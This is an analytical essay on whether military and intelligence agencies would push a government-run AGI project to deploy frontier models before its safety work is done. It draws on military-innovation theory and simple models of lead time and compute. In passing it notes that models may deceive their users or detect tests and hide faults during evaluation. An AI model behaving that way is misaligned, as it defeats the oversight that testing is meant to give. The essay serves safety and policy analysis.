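# Pressure from defense and intelligence agencies to use a superior AI capability

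## The argument and what it assumes

In debates about artificial intelligence, a state project is a single development effort that a government owns or directs and that replaces or absorbs the country's competing AI companies. It would build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, usually with the goal of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. The idea entered official U.S. policy discussions in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on a year of work and more than 100 interviews to examine how the country could run such a project and how it might fail.

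Some supporters hope that a state project would get ahead of its foreign rivals and then slow down, using the time to make its models safe. The objection is that military and intelligence agencies would press to use the models as soon as they could break into computer networks, analyze intelligence or help design weapons, and that the money already spent would make it even harder to hold back.

No state project exists in the United States today. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, found that the country was not close to formal nationalization. It expects the government to move in stages, first asking to see the models, then gaining a say over who may use them, then building them into its own operations, and taking ownership only if all that fails or a crisis comes. *Soft Nationalization* likewise calls a new Manhattan Project unrealistic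 for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding. Others think a takeover is fairly likely. Participants in a forecasting workshop described in IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* gave an average probability of 34% that a government-led project would build the first very advanced AI, assuming that someone in the US built it by 2035. Their average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%. Some people still call for a takeover. In October, Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. Even without a takeover, a company that took much of its direction from the government would face a weaker form of the same pressures.

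### Why a project without competitors might slow down

A project's lead is the time a rival would need to match what the project can do now. Spending the lead on safety means slowing or pausing while ahead to study and correct the models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that the lead available for this is one to three years if the US government secures it, and two to nine months if a leading company has only its own lead to use.

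Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the hopeful case in *The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues, roughly, that several American companies are racing and at least some of them will neglect safety to win. The country may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety problems, but a company that slows down alone gets overtaken. A merged project would have no domestic competitors. It could also guard its models better, and a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model. The decision to wait would rest with the project's single chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, similarly argues that a government project could set one list of thresholds for pausing, without worrying that the least careful company would profit by ignoring them.

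Aschenbrenner imagines government leaders with ambiguous safety measurements who must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the model. He is not confident that they would cope. The same chapter describes the effort as "integrally a defense project", calls for a complete reshaping of US forces within years, and makes defensive deployment the initial priority. In this plan, the lead is therefore both time for safety work and a military advantage to exploit before it fades.

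In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that centralizing would buy much time. They argue that the bigger the US lead, the less reason the country has to race. Pooling its computing power could enlarge that lead, but China might respond by pooling its own, and the merged American project might lose speed to bureaucracy and weaker innovation. Their most relevant point here is that if Washington centralizes partly to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment might become politically harder, even with a larger lead. This worry is plausible but needs evidence, since Hadshar and Davidson give it only a few lines and no historical case in what they call a rough research note.

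Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, develop the idea in a scenario called the US National Project. The government merges the leading developers, or champions one of them, and races toward AI far smarter than human experts. One possible aim is a military advantage so large that the US could stop other countries' dangerous AI work. Barnett and Scher grant that centralizing could extend the lead and ease the time pressure on the project. They still rate the danger of losing control of the AI as high, because people working in a hurry notice fewer problems, and they recommend an international halt instead. Their list of seven ways the project could fail includes an insufficient lead, war and misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. It also includes the government not using superintelligence at all for fear of abuses of power, but it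 omits the opposite failure, in which agencies use the models too soon.

### Four claims

The objection is easier to test in pieces. Call the armed services, defense ministry offices and intelligence agencies that would use the models the customer agencies, and call their use in real missions, as opposed to testing or research, operational use. The objection then needs four things to be true:

1. Early value: the models become useful for military or intelligence work before the project finishes its safety work.
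2. Immediate demand: the customer agencies want them in operational use at once.
3. Agency influence: the agencies get their way against those who would rather wait.
4. Cost to safety: operational use consumes the lead, or the resources that the safety work needs.

The objection requires all four claims to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole objection about a 41% chance.

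Early value has good support in one field, hacking. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicted that AI hacking would scare people before AI bioterrorism did, partly because models were improving so fast at writing code. In 2026 Anthropic held its model Mythos back from general release because of its hacking ability, and by June, according to reports that The Cairo Review cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Early value would gain support if a model did a military job well while its developers still could not vouch for its behavior, and lose support if a model did well in tests but then spent years waiting for data, equipment and trained users. Chessen and Martell (2025) give a reason to expect some of this delay in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, where they reject the idea of AGI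 as a "wonder weapon" and compare it to a general-purpose technology, whose value depends on how well a country applies it. The case for early value is weaker in weapons design, because even an excellent design still has to be tested and manufactured.

Officials and former officials have been frank about the demand for immediate use. Aaron Estes, who spent 25 years in defense and intelligence, says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to speed of deployment and willingness to use them in real work. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which the think tank CNAS (2026) quotes, rates moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Actions would be better evidence than these statements. Requests, budgets and deadlines that come before the safety results would support the claim of immediate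 demand, while a service that ignored a useful weapon or an agency that asked for delay would count against it. Incentives also differ between agencies, because a spy agency that depends on secrecy has a reason to leave a capability unused, and an army preparing for war may not.

A state project differs from a company most in how much influence agencies have over it. In early 2026 Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon two uses of its models, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, because it was an outside supplier. Students in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* objected to this, arguing that no maker of artillery or rifles gets a veto over their use. A state project has no outside supplier that could refuse. The fictional scenario *AI 2027* illustrates the mechanism, though it proves nothing. In it, senior defense officials share the decision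 on whether to slow down, and they stand to lose power if research slows. However, a single chain of command also lets a president refuse a general. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that a project run jointly with allies would be less prone to misuse than a purely national one. Agencies would have to persuade more people in a joint project. Sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered, can add to the pressure, since leaders who have spent heavily may feel bound to show results. The most relevant evidence would come from cases in which someone with authority wanted to wait and an agency wanted to proceed. Cases in which nobody asked for the weapon don't show who would have prevailed.

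On the claim that agency use would harm safety, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race has helped speed up military adoption and that safety thresholds have fallen as a result. That would be a real harm to safety standards, but it could happen with the lead intact. Direct support for the claim would be evidence that chips, staff or time had moved from safety work to missions, or that a rival had sped up after seeing the models at work. If agencies ran the models secretly on spare machines and the lead held, the claim would fail even if the other three were true.

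### Building faster, and using what exists

Hadshar and Davidson's political worry is about whether leaders would stop training stronger models. The "military race pressure" that Barnett and Scher expect AGI projects to face is also about building models. Pressure to use a model is different because it concerns one that already exists. A project could race toward superintelligence without letting the military use its models. An agency might be content with the model it has and prefer that nobody change it, since each new version means more testing and retraining. A general demanding a model this year is therefore good evidence of immediate demand, but weak evidence that the project will train the next one sooner.

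It also matters whether the agencies want the model for defense, which includes finding and repairing flaws in their own country's software, or for offense, which includes breaking into someone else's. The case for haste is much stronger for defense. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges a swift effort to patch the flaws that frontier models reveal before adversaries exploit them, and asks software users to strengthen their defenses, ideally within months. Even a very cautious project leader might agree to that. But a flaw that a model finds in common software can be either repaired or exploited, so much depends on who holds the model. The NSA both protects government networks and attacks foreign ones. In the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, it had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defense, did not.

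### How use could consume a lead

The most direct route is computing power. The same chips can train models, run safety experiments and answer an intelligence analyst's questions, so when chips are scarce, every mission takes them from other work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan for a company with a lead of one to twelve months. By default, the company would pause once AI systems could automate most safety research. From then on, that research would depend on chips to run the AI systems, so diverting chips could set it back much as losing researchers would.

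The human staff is also small, and Aschenbrenner pictures a core team of a few hundred researchers. Someone has to adapt a model to classified networks, train its users and find out why it failed on a mission. The people best able to do this are often those who would otherwise be studying the model's faults.

Using a model also reveals what it can do. A break-in leaves traces that may show the victim that such a capability exists and which vulnerabilities to fix. Rivals may then speed up. Hadshar and Davidson think centralizing alone would probably prompt China to speed up, and Chessen and Martell fear that even planning on the model of the Manhattan Project could start a militarized race. An actual attack would be a stronger signal than either. But a rival already going as fast as it can cannot speed up, so provoking it would do the project little harm.

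Missions may also come to depend on an unfinished model. Suppose a military command plans its operations around one, and the safety team later finds that the model deceives its users. A pause before deployment would have delayed the project by some months, but a pause now would also take a working tool away from people in the field. The Cairo Review expects this kind of dependence to harden the government's position, because once frontier models become central to cyber operations or targeting, the state will demand assured access and the right to override the developer. This harm can't be measured in months of delay, and it could outlast the others because agencies can hand back chips more easily than they can abandon a mission.

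### An illustration with numbers

The costs in chips and time do lend themselves to a simple calculation. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let L be the lead in months, a the share of all computing power that the agencies take, and s the share of the remainder that the project gives to safety. The amount of safety work, measured in months at full computing power, is then

L × (1 − a) × s.

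If the project has a 12-month lead, spends half its computing power on safety and puts none to operational use, it gets the equivalent of 6 months of safety work at full computing power. If the agencies take 40% of the computing power and rivals respond by cutting the lead to 9 months, half of the remaining 60% goes to safety. That is 30% of the total for 9 months, equivalent to 2.7 months at full power.

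| Case | Lead (months) | Share of all computing power on safety | Full-power safety work (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operational use | 12 | 50% | 6.0 |
| Rivals speed up, agencies take nothing | 9 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Agencies take 40%, rivals do not react | 12 | 30% | 3.6 |
| Agencies take 40% and rivals speed up | 9 | 30% | 2.7 |
| The same, but the project gives all the rest to safety | 9 | 60% | 5.4 |
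| The same, but the agencies' 40% comes entirely out of safety | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |

In the last two rows, the agencies take the same 40%, but the result differs by a factor of six, depending on whether the chips come from safety research or from training stronger models. Anyone making the argument therefore has to show both that agencies would take a large share of the chips and which work would lose them.

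Whether a fall from 6 months to 2.7 matters depends on how hard the safety problem is, which nobody knows. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Anthropic's view that building safe advanced AI could lie anywhere between very easy and impossible. If two months of work is enough, the agencies' share does no harm in this calculation. If the key problems need years or decades, which Barnett and Scher consider possible, 6 months would not have been enough either. The objection is strongest between these cases, when a few months determine whether the problem is solved in time. The formula also crudely assumes that safety research needs only computing power. If researchers mostly need time to think, the table overstates the harm from losing chips and understates the harm from losing months.

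### What use might give back

Operational use could also help the safety work. Some models can distinguish tests from real use, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, and may hide faults during testing. A limited trial on real missions might expose problems that laboratory tests would miss, provided someone on the classified side reports them to the safety team. Operational use may also bring funding, since an agency that relies on a model has its own reasons to pay for making it reliable. CNAS argues that alignment will become increasingly important even to a Pentagon with a high tolerance for risk.

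Military work might even lengthen the lead. The roadmap in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* lists military applications and weapons research among the ways to buy time for safety, though it calls weapons research obviously dangerous. Barnett and Scher, who oppose the whole project, suggest that aiming for one specific strategic capability may be much safer than building superintelligence and then looking for a use, because the AI could stay weaker. On this view, early use could partly replace the race to build superintelligence.

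To make up for the safety work it displaces, agency use would have to lengthen the lead or make the remaining safety work more productive. In the illustration, where the agencies take 40% of the computing power and half of the rest goes to safety, the lead would have to grow from 12 months to 20 to restore the original 6 months of safety work. If the lead instead shrank to 9 months, each unit of safety work would have to become about 2.2 times as productive. In a small trial where the agencies took 5% of the computing power and rivals did not react, a productivity gain of about 5% would be enough, and finding a single serious fault early might well provide it.

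## What theories of military innovation predict

These costs and benefits arise only if the customer agencies want the models early. Political scientists have studied a closely related question since the 1980s. They ask why armed services make major changes in how they fight. They call such changes military innovation, a term that covers new organization and new doctrine (a service's agreed principles for fighting) as well as new equipment. Their cases are mostly tanks, aircraft, ships and missiles, so applying their theories to a model that excels at hacking, analysis or weapons design takes some interpretation. Most of the theories bear on immediate demand and a few on agency influence. Overall, they support the objection less than its supporters might expect.

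### Change from outside or from within

Scholars often call Barry Posen the father of the field (Griffin, *Military Innovation Studies*, 2017). In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen uses the cases of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars to compare two bodies of theory. According to organization theory, large organizations reduce uncertainty by sticking to familiar routines, so a service left alone will stagnate. According to balance-of-power theory, political leaders examine their armed forces closely and make them change when a foreign threat grows. Posen therefore argues that a service changes after a defeat or when worried civilians intervene, often with help from "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas.

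If a state project offered a military service a model that finds flaws in enemy networks, Posen's theory predicts that officers would make little use of it until a rival used something similar against them or a civilian ordered them to adopt it. The service already has plans, trained people and procedures that do without the model, and nobody can prove in peacetime that it would work in a war. Pressure on the project would then come mainly from the political leaders above it. The Pentagon's "AI-first" orders of January 2026 fit this pattern as a civilian intervention, and the services' slow authorization of software fits it too. The orders call for new models within 30 days of release, but Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, finds that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks.

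This is only partly reassuring, because Posen expects civilians to intervene when they are alarmed, and in a country that sets up a state project to beat China, civilians are alarmed from the start.

Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gives civilians a much smaller part. He argues that in peacetime, respected senior officers notice that the security environment has changed and develop a new theory of how to win the next war. They turn the theory into new tasks for units to master, then create promotion paths for the younger officers who master them. Change can happen only as fast as those officers are promoted. An American officer usually needs more than twenty years to become a general or admiral, while Greenblatt thinks the US government could secure a lead of about three years at most. If Rosen is right, no service will have rebuilt itself around frontier models before the lead is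 gone.

Rosen treats new technology separately. He argues that when planners don't know which enemy or war to expect, they do best to hedge by developing several options and putting off large purchases. In a state project, this predicts that agencies will make many early requests for access, trials and prototypes, but run few missions that depend on the model. Someone counting requests could easily mistake hedging for a demand for operational use.

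### The pull of the offensive

Posen also argues that services prefer offensive doctrines. Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive*, published the same year, examines the French, German and Russian general staffs, which planned to attack in 1914 even though modern firepower favored the defender. Snyder attributes much of this preference for attacking to the staffs' organizational interests. An attacker chooses the time and place and can follow a prepared plan, while a defender has to improvise. Offensive plans also require larger forces and give officers a reason to keep civilians out of the details. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation* adds that striking first is tempting even for the forces of a country satisfied with the status quo.

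These theories therefore predict that the military side of a project will care more about a model's ability to exploit software flaws than its ability to repair them, and will argue that time is short. Van Evera (2001) argues in *Militarism* that professional militaries exaggerate both first-move advantages and "windows of opportunity", the periods in which a state could act before its position worsens. An officer who thinks this way would treat a twelve-month lead as a limited time in which to act. Van Evera's argument is the closest in this literature to the objection.

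Van Evera thinks militaries want civilians "to buy force, not to use it", because officers depend on a single employer, compete for scarce promotions and do better when the organization grows. A 1971 study found that in every year since the Second World War, the US military had asked for 25 to 35 percent more than the president and Congress judged adequate. Requests for the project's chips might well be similarly high, whether or not anyone had a mission in mind for them.

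The evidence that military officers are hawkish is mixed. Israeli officers pressed for war before 1956 and 1967, but German generals were more cautious than Hitler, and senior commanders in Italy and Finland also argued for restraint. Van Evera calls this a back-of-the-envelope count and says that nobody has done a worldwide survey. Officers who did push for war had mostly come to believe their own publicity, a process called "blowback". A command that spends a year telling the president that an AI model will decide the next war may likewise persuade itself to use it.

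An army at peace can buy weapons without using them, but a spy agency such as the NSA carries out its mission every day and would have every reason to use a new model the same week it acquired it. Van Evera's finding is therefore some reassurance about how armies will use new weapons, but very little about how signals intelligence agencies will use AI.

### Bargaining between agencies

Another tradition treats a government as a collection of organizations and officials rather than a single decision maker. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), on the Cuban missile crisis, explains government action partly by the routines organizations follow and partly by bargaining among officials whose policy positions reflect their jobs. Morton Halperin's *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) adds the idea of organizational essence, the dominant view inside an agency of its mission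 and the capabilities that mission needs. Agencies fight hardest over whatever affects this essence, and they guard their independence.

If that is right, each agency will ask for the models that do its own core work and will object when a rival gets them. The NSA would want control of a model that breaks into networks, and the CIA would not want to ask the NSA's permission to use it. Bargaining of this kind usually gives every agency something without anyone having to decide on the total. If five agencies each get 8% of the project's chips, together they take 40%, the same share that did so much damage in the earlier illustration.

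Rivalry can also distort estimates of the threat. Van Evera notes that in the late 1950s Air Force intelligence believed in a larger "missile gap" with the Soviet Union than Army or Navy intelligence did, and the gap justified the Air Force's budget. A project head can expect the most alarming reports on Chinese AI to come from agencies that are asking for access, though those reports may still be accurate.

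Agencies also slant their advice about their own plans. Gelb and Halperin's *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* describes the assurances that preceded the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by CIA-backed exiles in 1961. The planners said that if the landing failed, the men would go to the nearby mountains and fight as guerrillas. But fewer than a third of them had any guerrilla training, an almost impenetrable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains, and nobody had told their leaders to go there. A project head who asks whether an agency could withdraw a model that misbehaved might get a similarly unreliable assurance.

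Van Evera explains why such answers are hard to check. Secrecy and technical complexity give militaries a near-monopoly on information about their own affairs, and civilians defer to them. This is the literature's best support for agency influence, but it applies only partly to a state project. The project's researchers would know the model better than any general could, and the agencies would know the missions, so neither side could easily judge the other's claims.

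### What adoption costs

According to Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), how fast an innovation spreads depends on how much money it requires and how much it disrupts adopters' recruiting, training and doctrine. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require major organizational changes, so few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet some armed groups never adopted it because it would have disrupted how they operated.

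In a state project, the government has already paid for the chips and the training runs. Unless the project charges for access, an agency pays almost nothing to use the model, so how fast it adopts the model depends only on how much adoption would disrupt its organization. Agencies that can fit a model into an existing job should therefore move very fast, and agencies that would have to reorganize should move about as slowly as they always have. This prediction is much less clear in a market where each agency pays a supplier.

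Horowitz's own writing on AI suggests that militaries will adopt it slowly. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to the combustion engine and electricity, "enabling" technologies whose military effect depended on how organizations used them. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects moving first to bring a limited advantage in most applications because AI is a general-purpose technology, and thinks that using it effectively could require changes that established forces would find hard. If first movers gain little, agencies have less reason to hurry, though they may hurry anyway if Van Evera is right about how officers perceive windows of opportunity and vulnerability.

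The theory is hard to apply in advance because there is no agreed way to measure an organization's flexibility. Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum, objected to Horowitz's use of age to measure the flexibility of terrorist groups and argued that size was a better measure. The choice can change the result for an organization like the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which may seem rigid because it was founded in 1958, but flexible because its staff still numbers only in the hundreds.

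A decision to adopt may also come to nothing. Lopez, in *Innovating in War*, notes that militaries often fail to adopt useful innovations even in wartime, and studies the special-purpose units they sometimes put in charge of the work. A state project might contain such a unit from the start, perhaps a liaison office with officers from each agency. That office would be useful for running careful trials, but its staff would also lobby continually for using the models.

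### Where the schools disagree

Adam Grissom's 2006 review sorted research on military innovation into four schools, which Griffin summarizes. One, associated with Posen, explains innovation by relations between civilians and the military, another by rivalry between services, a third (Rosen's) by rivalry between branches within a service, and the last by culture. The schools disagree about who has to act before anything changes, and so about where to look for the first sign of pressure on a state project, such as the White House for Posen's school or the promotion boards for Rosen's.

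Theories of interservice rivalry predict that when one agency gets the model, others will resent being left out and demand it too. A project that grants a single exception will soon have to explain its refusals. The standard cases for these theories are American weapons programs of the Cold War, such as Polaris, the submarine-launched missile that gave the Navy a place in a nuclear mission dominated by the Air Force. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff, from the cultural school, add that militaries copy other professional militaries and change after external shocks. Demand might therefore stay low for a long time and then jump after one visible foreign success.

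Grissom's main criticism was that all four schools look at change from the top down. Since then, as Griffin recounts, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan have led to many studies of soldiers who made changes themselves. Nina Kollars examined the crews who armored and armed their own supply trucks. Their improvised networks solved the immediate problem but did not necessarily change the army permanently. Sergio Catignani found that skillful improvisation at lower levels may even reduce the pressure on an institution to learn.

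For frontier models, this could be the quickest route. An analyst with a login can use a model without any new doctrine, and so can an operator who needs a piece of enemy code explained. Thousands of people might come to rely on a model before it is officially approved. The project's leaders would then face a dependence that no general requested, and they might discover it only when they tried to switch the model off.

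### Innovations that weakened the force

Scholars of military innovation have mostly studied changes that worked. Grissom noticed that they tacitly counted a reform as an innovation only if it made a force more effective, and Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the American military and reported none. This focus on success makes it easy to assume that a service is foolish if it is slow to innovate. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, quotes Posen's warning that neither innovation nor stagnation is good in itself, then discusses the work of Kendrick Kuo, who argues that innovation can do real damage.

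In Kuo's explanation, a service whose commitments grow while its resources shrink bets on a new capability to close the gap, and cuts older capabilities to fund it before anyone knows whether it works. The British army did this with tanks between the world wars. It built armored brigades that consisted almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little help from infantry or artillery. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, these brigades did badly against German forces that had kept tanks, infantry and artillery together.

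Kuo's theory is unusual in this literature because it predicts that overstretched organizations will be eager to adopt a new capability. An overstretched intelligence service might hand its translation to a model and let its linguists go. An overstretched army might cut staff officers because a model can draft plans. Either organization would then be unable to stop using the model, and that dependence would make a later pause hard. But this process takes time. The British made their mistakes with armored forces over two decades, and a project's lead might not last long enough for an agency to dismantle very much. The theory also doesn't apply to a service whose budget is growing as fast as its tasks.

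Theories of military innovation mostly explain why enthusiasts fail to get new capabilities adopted. Such enthusiasts have always been common, and every service has people who would push for a powerful AI model the day it appeared. Military Strategy Magazine quotes the strategist Colin Gray on the "excited advocates" of new weapons, whose claims, with the possible exception of nuclear weapons, have rarely stayed persuasive for long.

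### A literature about reluctance

Theories of military innovation pose a serious difficulty for the objection. Posen expects military services to resist innovation, Rosen expects it to take them a generation, and Horowitz expects them to stall whenever change is disruptive. Van Evera thinks that militaries resist innovation even more than most organizations, because change threatens careers that are already precarious. MIT OpenCourseWare concludes that broader innovations should be harder to carry out, especially in peacetime, when little can be proved. Recent writing on military AI points the same way. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* argues that the Pentagon has historically failed at adoption rather than invention, and that the hardest problem with the 2026 strategy will be enforcing it where it clashes with incumbents' interests.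 From this literature alone, one would expect a state project to struggle to interest its customers.

The theories are of limited use here because they explain major changes in how a service fights, and the objection depends on much less than that. A spy agency could run a model day and night and take a third of the project's chips without changing its organization, which would not count as innovation by the field's definition.

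The other limit is that intelligence agencies get feedback faster than armed forces do. MIT OpenCourseWare stresses that most armed forces go for years without a reliable test of their capabilities, and much military conservatism comes from this. An officer who cannot find out whether a new method works has good reason to keep the old one. In an intelligence agency, by contrast, a signals analyst learns within hours whether a model's translation made sense, and a hacker learns within minutes whether a break-in worked.

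### Improving a mission or displacing it

One natural answer to the objection is that agencies embrace what improves an existing mission and resist what displaces their people or platforms. MIT OpenCourseWare credits the basic idea to the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that militaries rarely object to better weapons but have trouble seeing what those weapons imply for doctrine, tactics and organization. Military Strategy Magazine traces a related idea, disruptive innovation, to boardrooms and business schools. In a familiar case of resistance, Van Evera notes, the US Navy between the world wars opposed efforts to make it shift resources from battleships to aircraft carriers.

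A use of a model is mission-improving if it helps the same people, under the same bosses, do the same job better. It is mission-displacing if it moves the job, its budget or its route to promotion to other people or to machines. The distinction is useful only if analysts work out who would lose posts, money or command before they see what the agency does. Otherwise they can explain any quick adoption as an improvement and any delay as fear of displacement.

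**Signals intelligence.** Agencies that intercept communications collect far more than their staff can read. A model that translates, sorts and flags intercepts relieves that shortage, and a model that finds software flaws opens new sources. The distinction predicts demand within weeks, because the agency's leaders would lose nothing even if some linguists lost work. The NSA's reported use of Mythos by June 2026 fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence for the theory because the fact was already well known. A less obvious prediction is that the agency will want early access for itself and delay for everybody else, since a model that anyone can buy would end its advantage over other hackers and might expose its secret methods.

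**Offensive cyber.** Military hackers should want help finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, since this is already their job. They would have less reason to want a model that ran whole operations alone, though a commander short of operators might welcome it. Cooperation between services would be slower. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, innovations that cross the boundaries between services should fare worst, and a plan in which hackers shut down a radar minutes before Air Force jets arrive crosses several. Spies may also object, because an attack that disables a network can end the access they were using to listen. Adoption should therefore come early in the cyber units' own campaigns and years later in joint war plans.

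In intelligence analysis, the response to a model depends on what it writes. Summaries and first drafts make the analyst's job better, and analysts can start using them without anyone's approval. If the model's own judgments went straight to the president, it would take over the work on which analysts build their careers. The theories therefore predict that analysts will use models heavily as assistants but fight to keep their own names on the final assessment. An agency could use many chips this way while still claiming that nothing had changed.

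After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories began relying on supercomputer simulations. Scientists who already work this way should welcome a model that speeds up their designs. The armed services that would have to buy the resulting weapons may not, particularly if a new weapon replaces a platform that a community of officers is loyal to. Rosen's account of hedging also suggests that the laboratories would use the model early in design but that the weapons would be fielded slowly. The laboratories could still be a problem for a state project because they would compete with the safety team for chips long before anyone built a weapon.

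**Command.** The distinction predicts the longest delay here. A model that allocates aircraft or picks targets does the work commanders are promoted for, and it affects every branch. It also adds a new source of uncertainty to an organization that tries hard to avoid it. Staffs may still use models to draft plans, and a service can adopt AI in pieces that threaten nobody. Courtney describes how AI tends to enter the US Army as a component of existing programs. A targeting aid for a combat vehicle, for example, belongs to the office that manages the vehicle, and the vehicle, its crew and that office all remain.

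History does not fit neatly into a distinction between innovations that improve a service's existing work and those that displace it. Professional habit can block even an improvement. In the First World War the Royal Navy resisted convoys, as Van Evera notes, although protecting merchant ships was already its job and convoys required no new kind of ship. Rivalry can also push a service into displacing its own way of working. In the late 1950s the US Army, which was losing money and standing to the Air Force, reorganized its divisions for a nuclear battlefield, then dropped the new design within a few years. An innovation can also begin as an improvement and later displace existing work, as aircraft carriers did. The US Navy first valued them largely as scouts for its battleships.

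Even so, a narrower version of the objection holds with the repair. On that version, early demand is likely to come from signals intelligence, cyber units and analysts, and unlikely to come from combat commanders unless civilians or a crisis force them to adopt the capability. Agencies that work in secret are less likely to alarm a rival than an army parading a new weapon, so early use is less likely to provoke China into speeding up than it first appears. The danger to the project's supply of chips and expert staff is no smaller, because intelligence agencies always have more data to read.

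Some of the theories differ enough in their predictions that readers can use events to distinguish between them. In the table, speed means the time from a working model to operational use, unless otherwise noted.

| Theory | Predicted speed | Likely to push first | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posen: civilian intervention | Slow until a defeat or a civilian order | Political leaders | Services demand operational use with no scare and no order |
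| Rosen: change from within | Trials early; a new way of fighting in about 20 years | Senior officers with a new theory of victory | A service rebuilds itself around models within five years, without new promotion paths |
| Snyder and Van Evera: appeal of the offensive | Quick to acquire; slower to use in war | Cyber and strike commands | Services offered both kinds of use put defense first |
| Allison and Halperin: bargaining | Quick requests, uneven access | Agencies whose core mission the model touches | An agency freely gives a rival control of a model central to its own mission |
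| Rivalry between services | Slow at first, then faster with each grant of access | The rivals of the first user | One agency gains from a model and its rivals don't ask for it |
| Horowitz: adoption capacity | Fast where little has to change | Analysts and signals intelligence | Uses that require major reorganization spread before cheap, simple ones |
| Kuo: harmful innovation | Fast, with cuts to older capabilities | Services whose tasks outgrow their budgets | Well-funded services cut proven capabilities soonest |
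| Mission-improving or mission-displacing | Weeks to months for intelligence; years for command | Signals intelligence and cyber units | Commanders hand decisions to models before analysts accept them as assistants |

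## Models of when to use a capability that will not last

Theories of military innovation explain haste and delay mainly by the interests of organizations. But even an agency that doesn't want a bigger budget or mission could have a good reason to use a new capability early, because the capability may stop working. For example, a spy agency that knows of a flaw in a foreign ministry's software can exploit it only until someone repairs it, which may happen even if the agency never uses it.

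### The choice between acting and waiting

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models an agency that holds one "resource", meaning a way to break into a particular target. Each year the agency learns what is at stake. One year it may be at war with the target, and another year it may only want to steal a new technology. It knows how often large and small stakes occur, but not when the next large ones will come. The paper compares the problem to deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy. It may be better to save the agent for an important event, but by then the enemy may have discovered the deception.

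The model uses five quantities:

- s, the stakes this year (in this section s no longer means the share of computing power spent on safety)
- P, persistence, the probability that the resource will still work next year if the agency does not use it now
- S, stealth, the probability that it will still work next year if the agency does use it now
- w, the discount factor, which is the value today of a gain of 1 next year
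- V, the value of the resource, counting both present and expected future gains

The agency's best policy is to pick a threshold T and act whenever the stakes reach it. If q is the chance that they do so in a given year, and G is the average gain when they do, then

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV.

The first term covers the years in which the agency acts, when it collects the gain and the resource survives with probability S. The second term covers the years in which it waits, when the resource survives with probability P.

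The threshold follows from comparing the two options in a single year. Acting is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the agency should act when s is at least

T = w(P − S)V.

This formula follows from Axelrod and Iliev's equation, though they don't write it out because they find the best threshold by calculating V for each candidate. P − S is how much using the resource lowers its chance of survival. If using it doesn't lower that chance, the threshold is zero and the agency should use it whatever the stakes.

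### A worked example

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that they reach T is then 1 − T, and the average gain when they do is (1 + T)/2. Putting these into the equation for V, and replacing V with T/(w(P − S)), gives

T² − 2bT + 1 = 0, where b = (1 − wS)/(w(P − S)).

The solution between 0 and 1 is T = b − √(b² − 1). With w = 0.9, P = 0.9 and S = 0.3, b is about 1.35 and the threshold is about 0.44. If persistence (P) drops to 0.5, b rises to about 4.06 and the threshold falls to about 0.13.

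| Persistence P | Stealth S | Threshold T | Value V | Share of years in which the agency acts, while the exploit works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.68 | 100% |

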